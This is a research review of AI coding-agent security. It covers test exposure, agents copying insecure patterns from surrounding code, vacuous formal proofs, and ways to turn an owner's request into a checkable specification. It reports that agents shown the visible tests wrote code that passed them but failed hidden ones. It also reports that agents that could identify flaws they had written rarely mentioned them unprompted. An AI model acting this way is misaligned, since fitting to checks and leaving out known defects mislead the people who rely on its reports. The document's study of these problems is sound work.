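The researchers recorded 2,705 attempts, but these came from running a handful of models repeatedly on the same 31 tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results are best read as descriptions of what happened on these tasks.

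Showing a model all the visible tests in advance raised its success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points across nine combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen3-32B gained the most, rising from 22.2% to 73.3% on one benchmark. On the same tasks, a general security reminder cut that model's success rate to 11.1%, although it raised another model's from 28.9% to 44.4%. Visible functional tests alone also helped, but less than the full set. This is some of the clearest evidence that specific instructions matter, at least for a small model that makes little use of vague ones.

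In two of the nine combinations, results got worse when the model was shown the tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on a benchmark where it was already doing well. In one task on SQL injection, its code passed every visible test but failed a hidden one that checked whether the data stayed intact. A model that has seen the tests may write code that fits the examples but follows the rest of the description less closely.

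Overall, when models had seen the visible tests, 73 of the 389 programs that passed all of them (18.8%) failed a hidden test. When models had not seen the visible tests, 12 of the 213 that passed (5.6%) failed a hidden test. One program that checked web addresses passed every visible test but accepted malicious addresses with extra subdomains or encoded characters. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of security if the agent saw the test beforehand.

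Liang and colleagues started from identical programs and varied only whether the model received the results of failed tests. Of 465 programs, returning the raw results fixed 83 that had failed and broke three that had been correct. But if a program passes all the visible tests, the model receives no failed results to act on. In one set, all 55 programs passed, so the model revised none of them, and five then failed a hidden test. More rounds of revision wouldn't have fixed those five unless someone had written another test.

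The programs were small, and the models had no tools and at most two chances to revise. A coding agent could write its own tests but would face the same limitation, as Kimi-K3's 33 successful checks on a vulnerable file importer illustrate.

### Existing code as an unstated specification

When a user asks an agent to extend an existing program, the existing code gives the agent a lot of information that the user never types. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (ETH Zurich, November 2026) held the task and instructions fixed and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

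In the first experiment, three agents each built 96 web applications in folders next to other finished applications. These neighbours were unrelated to the new application, and the prompt didn't mention them. Agents produced correct and secure code 3.4 percentage points less often with insecure neighbours than when working alone, and 4.4 points more often with secure neighbours, a gap of 7.8 points between the two conditions.

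The second experiment used real C and C++ projects. The researchers removed a piece of code in which a memory error had once occurred and had an agent write a replacement. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary safety checks or lacked them. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and a known attack didn't crash it, so the success rate doesn't show how often the new code did its job. Across five agents and 20 pairs of tasks, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the checks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

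An agent should treat existing code as a specification only where the code reflects a deliberate choice. If other pages in the invoice application let only the uploader delete a file, an agent adding a new page should do the same, because the existing rule is good evidence of what the manager wants. Nobody chose a missing bounds check as a policy, so an agent that copies it is wrong to treat it as something the manager wants.

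One part of the first experiment suggests that agents don't infer much about the owner. When the neighbours had only weaknesses that couldn't occur in the new application, the effect on the new application's security was small and inconsistent. If the agents had taken insecure neighbours as a sign of a careless owner, they should have become less careful in general. They seem instead to have copied particular patterns, much as Copilot did in 2021, when the style of one database function determined the security of the next.

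Instructions changed how much the agents copied from surrounding code but did not make them more selective about what they copied. Telling them to follow the project's style increased the influence of both good and bad examples. In the C and C++ projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's gap between secure and insecure surrounding code grew from 49 to 55 points. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced both the harm from insecure code and the benefit from secure code. A general reminder to follow security best practices raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 100% when the surrounding code was secure, but only to 68% when it was insecure.

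The researchers then questioned three of the agents that had written vulnerable C or C++ code. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the right one in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere. An agent's later explanation may not describe what actually produced the code, but here the controlled comparison supports it. The agents rarely warned of the flaw without being asked. Three of the five never mentioned it in their final messages, and Claude Opus 5.5, which mentioned it most often, did so in 11.8% of cases.

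A separate review after the work is finished therefore looks more promising than asking for one in the original prompt, which made little difference in the replay experiment. But the two studies used different tasks, and the ETH researchers didn't check whether the agents would fix what they found.

### What reminders, rules and tests supply

For general defects, a reminder prompts the agent to use what it mostly knows already. Owners agree that memory errors and settings files that run code are defects, so asking for secure code is in principle a complete instruction. With three of the agents, it was enough for about half the tasks involving such defects. A rule that names the defect can help an agent that wouldn't otherwise notice the risk. A test is most useful when the agent has tried to add a protection but got it wrong, provided the test's author anticipated a similar attack.

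Customary requirements need a signal that normal professional practice applies, and "ready for production" seems to provide one, though it doesn't specify how strong the protection should be. The freelancers who used Base64 when asked to store passwords securely had in effect been reminded about security. A rule requiring a slow, salted hash would have left them less room for error, but it can still be wrong for an unusual program, such as a password manager. Testing this protection requires checking how the passwords are stored in the database.

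A reminder gives the agent no information about the owner's policy, such as whether the accountant may open an invoice. It may also push the agent towards requiring a login, which suits some managers but not others. A rule settles the matter, but somebody has to ask the manager first. The tests then have to come in pairs, because an application that refused everyone would pass a test that only checked for improper access. One test should check that the accountant can open the invoice from the link without logging in, and the other that changing a digit in the link doesn't bring up another customer's invoice.

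## Methods for turning a request into a checkable security specification

Two tests can check that the accountant can open an invoice and a stranger can't, but somebody must first find out that the manager wants this policy. Several methods try to recover it. Some use a language model to draft a specification from the request, some take one from existing tests or standards, and some ask the user.

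Lahiri calls the general task *intent formalization*, which means automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check programs against.

### From examples to proofs

These specifications vary in strength. The weakest is a test, which gives one input and the result it should produce. For example, a request for one invoice should fail if it supplies the link to a different one. A contract is stronger because it states a condition that must hold every time a piece of code runs, and the program can check it while running. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, developers can state conditions that a tool tries to prove for every possible input before anyone uses the program. The strongest specifications are detailed enough for software to generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen has done this for 20 network message formats, turning the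 prose of internet standards into specifications and then into provably correct parsers.

Lahiri favours starting with low-effort tests for the points on which different programs would probably behave differently, and going further only where the application needs it. Models can already write some useful specifications. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects, model-written conditions caught one bug in eight. Each of those bugs comes with a repaired version, so researchers could tell whether a condition was right. The invoice application has no repaired version, and only the manager can confirm a specification for it.

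### Writing down the invoice rule

A specification can be unsound or incomplete. It is *sound* if it accepts every program the user would accept (*G* ⊆ *S*) and *complete* if it rejects every program the user would reject (*S* ⊆ *G*), where *G* is the set of programs the user would accept and *S* is the set of programs that satisfy the specification.

Suppose the manager wants team members and people with the link to be able to open an invoice, and nobody else. For a request *q* and an invoice *i*, let Opens(*q*, *i*) mean that the application sends the invoice in reply. The policy permits this if the request comes from a signed-in team member or contains the invoice's link:

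Permitted(*q*, *i*) = Team(*q*) ∨ Link(*q*, *i*)

The obvious way to write "only permitted users can read" is a one-way rule:

Opens(*q*, *i*) ⇒ Permitted(*q*, *i*), for all *q* and *i*

This rule is sound but incomplete, because an application that never shows anyone an invoice satisfies it: Opens is then always false. Lahiri describes the same mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

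The repair is the same in both cases, replacing the one-way arrow with a two-way one:

Opens(*q*, *i*) ⇔ Permitted(*q*, *i*), for all *q* and *i*

Now the application must also open the invoice for everyone who is permitted to read it, so the rule includes part of the functional specification. A practical version would add "while the server is running", because otherwise a brief outage would violate it.

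Nobody can compute what the manager would accept, so Lahiri estimates soundness and completeness from tests. A specification is sound on a set of tests if every correct result satisfies it. To estimate completeness, the method changes the correct results into wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects.

| Request | Correct result | Altered result | Does the one-way rule reject the altered result? | Does the two-way rule? |
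|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team member asks for invoice 1041 | opens | refused | no | yes |
| The accountant asks for 1041 with its link | opens | refused | no | yes |
| A customer asks for 1042 with the link for 1041 | refused | opens | yes | yes |
| A stranger asks for 1041 without a link | refused | opens | yes | yes |

The one-way rule is 50% complete on these tests and the two-way rule is 100% complete. But if all four tests had been attacks, the one-way rule would have scored 100% too. The correct results also depend on what the owner wants. A manager who wants only signed-in team members to open invoices would put "refused" in the accountant's row, and the two-way rule would then be unsound. Soundness and completeness measure how well a specification fits a set of tests, and the tests already reflect their writer's choice of policy.

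Even the two-way rule allows an insecure design that the four tests miss. If the application numbers its links, a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 has supplied the correct link for invoice 1042, so the rule permits the request. Preventing this requires another rule, that nobody can feasibly guess a link they haven't received. The two-way rule also covers only opening invoices, so the application could still reveal through its error messages which invoice numbers exist.

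Writing the rule down reveals a choice that ordinary English obscures. The manager might say "people I send it to", but the application can check only whether a request contains the link. If the accountant forwards the email, whoever receives it gets access. A manager who objects needs a different design, such as one that sends a code to the intended recipient's own address.

### Proofs of too little

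Models can now write both specifications and proofs, which makes it easy to produce a correct proof of something unimportant. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems in Dafny, using another team's published method. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval problems. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what the result must be), and only 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. For most programs, the verifier had therefore shown, for example, that the program finishes, but not that its answers are right.

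The 1.9% figure measures how the programs were put together, not how many had meaningful postconditions. It leaves out useful conditions written directly into a program and counts references to empty definitions. The published method also included no request for postconditions. The result does show that the share of programs a verifier accepts is nearly useless without an account of what the verifier checked.

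Requiring a link to the specification helps only if the specification is good. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that enforces the link for every program, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 14.8% failed on another. Their example of the problem is a specification for finding the largest number in a list. It accepts any non-negative answer, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets it.

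Models also write specifications that are too strict. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, includes a case in which a model required *k* to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in a list. The two could be equal, so the specification ruled out valid input. A similar error in an access rule would lock out someone the manager wanted to let in.

An unnoticed assumption can be more harmful than either. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a case in which researchers asked a model to formalise the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Similarly, if a model formalised the invoice rule while assuming that every request comes from a signed-in team member, it could prove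 the rule for an application with no access checks.

Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company that benefits if people think specifications need expert attention, but the studies they cite support that view. In one, 89.5% of an AI agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, language models used as judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written program specifications, so having a second model review the first is at best a partial remedy.

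### The 123-library proofs

Taking the security property from another source means a model doesn't have to invent it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, using the kind of proofs that used to take experts years.

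The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. The project turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Fuzz testing can try only some of those inputs. The proof checker Rocq, a separate program, verified Claude's proofs.

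OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, says the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. It also describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

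Several groups helped choose what to prove. The fuzz tests' writers chose which functions to exercise and which assertions to include, the standard's writers defined correct behaviour for zlib, and Anthropic and Theorem decided to rely on both. None of them had to ask who would use the libraries, because practically every owner wants a library that doesn't crash or corrupt memory. For general defects like these, the project is strong evidence that agents can deliver proofs as well as code.

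Even there, the guarantee is limited because the proofs assume single-threaded programs and a particular model of the processor and of Linux. OpenNET notes that the proofs also don't cover problems from libraries loaded while a program runs or from faulty hardware.

For the invoice application, the same property would establish that no uploaded file can crash the code that reads it. This is useful, but it would not rule out sending one customer's invoice to another, because the application can do that and still exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines "logic bugs" as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

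The technique could in principle handle an access rule. Someone would add an assertion that Permitted(*q*, *i*) holds whenever the application sends an invoice, and Claude would try to prove that the assertion never fails. A web application with a database and many simultaneous users would need a richer model than the one used for the libraries, but building it is an engineering problem. The properties couldn't be chosen the same way, however, because no existing fuzz test specifies whether this manager's accountant may read invoices.

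In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved. Keles also argues that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users, much as engineers can specify a car's engine more exactly than the comfort of its seat. Access rules only partly fit this pattern, because they concern users but are easy to state exactly once the owner has decided what they are.

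An agent can sometimes work out a program's rules without asking anyone. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that infers general properties that code should have and searches for inputs that violate them. It found bugs in popular packages such as NumPy and Pandas. Mathematical functions have properties that hold for every user, so the agent can check the code against something independent of it. But in a new invoice application, an access rule inferred from the code would mostly reflect the coding agent's own guesses.

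### Specification-driven development

Some teams write down much more before generating any code. In *specification-driven development*, a structured specification is the authoritative description of the software, and agents generate the code from it and regenerate it when the specification changes. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a cycle of specifying, planning, implementing and validating, with automated checks between the phases.

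Alenezi's review, which collected no new data, cites an enterprise case study in which security defects fell by 73% when a "constitution" of non-negotiable rules governed code generation. Like the fixed rule lists tested in prompt experiments, these rules can't determine an owner's policy, because they came from CWE and regulations. Lahiri notes that tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit keep their specifications in ordinary language, so a computer can't mechanically check code against them.

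In *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (June 2026), Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues suggest recording a chain of links for every protection as a way to handle rules specific to one application. The chain runs from a part of the system to a threat against it, then to a requirement, a rule for the programmer, the code that implements the rule, the test that checks it and the resulting evidence. A reviewer could use it to find out why a protection exists and whether anyone has tested it.

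The requirements have to be concrete enough to test. Instead of "prevent unauthorized access", Grynets and colleagues would write that a regular user must not read, update or delete another user's resource without an administrator role or explicit delegated permission. This rule could still be wrong for the invoice application. The manager asked for the whole team to have access, but if the colleague who uploads an invoice counts as its owner, the rule would stop the rest of the team from reading it.

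Grynets and colleagues tested part of this proposal. They had an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex build the server for a tennis-court booking service, then ran 221 hidden tests on it. The server typically failed 50 tests when the agent had no explicit security requirements, 42 when it had requirements from the OWASP standard ASVS, and 36 when it had the application-specific security model. The largest improvements were in business rules and protections for administrator accounts, where a general standard can help least.

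This result is encouraging but limited to one model and one application. It compares whole packages of requirements, so it can't show whether the chain of links helped or the agent benefited from more specific rules. The agent also had a detailed description of the service's interface. Grynets and colleagues warn that the security model may "hallucinate assumptions" if a specification omits roles and ownership rules, and the manager's ten-word request omits nearly all of them.

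### Asking where programs disagree

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, clarifies a request by asking the user about tests. A model writes several candidate programs for the request, along with possible tests. TiCoder picks tests on which the candidates give different results, shows the user one, and asks whether the result in the test is right. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then asks about another test.

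In Lahiri's example, a user asks for the elements that two lists share. The user approves a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], but rejects one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. The user evidently wants each shared element only once, and has conveyed this without reading code or writing a general rule.

In a 2024 study of TiCoder, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% of the time with it. The tool also reduced their mental effort. The study was small and used short benchmark problems and older models, so the exact figures don't apply to current agents, but people probably still judge examples more reliably than code.

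For the invoice application, if one candidate required a login and another used random links, TiCoder could ask whether the link should open the invoice for an accountant without an account. It would not ask this if every candidate used random links, because the candidates would not differ on this point. If each of *n* candidates independently has a flaw with probability *p*, they all share it with probability *pⁿ*. For a flaw that appears in 90% of programs, five candidates would all share it about 59% of the time.

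Real candidates are more alike than that calculation assumes. The totals from Deng, Fan and Meng's replay experiment imply that, among combinations of task and instructions where the flaw came back at least once, it came back in all three runs between 34% and 46% of the time. A loop that used the programs from those three runs as its candidates would have found no disagreement about the flaw. Using different models wouldn't always help, since all six agents in the Last Secure Code Benchmark leaked the signing password in syft.

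Even when candidates differ, the system has to find an input that reveals the difference. A safe file importer and an unsafe one give the same result for every ordinary settings file, so the tests must include hostile files. Lahiri also acknowledges that generating many candidates takes a lot of computation for large programs.

An agent could avoid some of these problems by comparing policies instead of programs. It would list decisions that owners of this kind of application might make differently and, for each one, describe a situation where the choice matters. The agent would then ask the question about the accountant even if it would have built the same design every time. The method still depends on the model identifying what another owner might want instead, and it needs testing.

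### What an office manager can judge

One objection is that people who need an agent to write their software can't judge security questions. Even a leading researcher needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem, so the manager couldn't tell whether the formula for the invoice rule is right. An answer from someone who doesn't understand the question may be worse than none, because a guess could be mistaken for a decision.

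The reply is that a lay user can judge concrete consequences. The manager knows the accountant, the customers and the team, and can say whether one customer should be able to see another's invoice. The manager is better informed on such questions than a security expert. TiCoder supports this reply only indirectly, because its participants were professional developers judging the results of small functions.

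Remote consequences are harder to judge. If the agent asks whether the accountant's link should still work next year, the manager will probably say yes, because that is convenient. The manager will probably say no if the agent instead asks whether someone who breaks into the accountant's email next year should find links that still open every invoice. Both questions concern the same setting, so the wording can largely decide the answer. A fairer question would describe both the convenience and the risk, and offer a compromise such as links that expire after the annual accounts are finished.

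The reply therefore works for most policies an owner sets, provided the agent explains what each choice would allow, but it doesn't extend to every security decision. The agent can ask fewer questions because it needn't ask about general defects or customary protections. If the choices about access, expiry, deletion and archives each had two options, there would be 16 possible policies, but four questions would be enough to identify the right one.

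Agents rarely ask for clarification in recorded sessions, and a benchmark that forbids questions gives them no reason to. A better test would give an agent the same short request from two simulated owners, one who wants outsiders to open invoices by link and one who doesn't. The agent could ask questions, and the graders would run each owner's tests. Regardless of programming skill, an agent that never asked could average no better than 50% on this decision, while one that asked could satisfy both owners. The score would also need to count questions, since a real owner might stop answering after twenty.

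Simulated owners always know what they want, so the experiment would also need real office managers. After the managers answered, researchers could show them the finished application doing what they chose, such as opening an invoice for someone who received a forwarded email. If many then changed their minds, their original answers would be a poor basis for judging the code.
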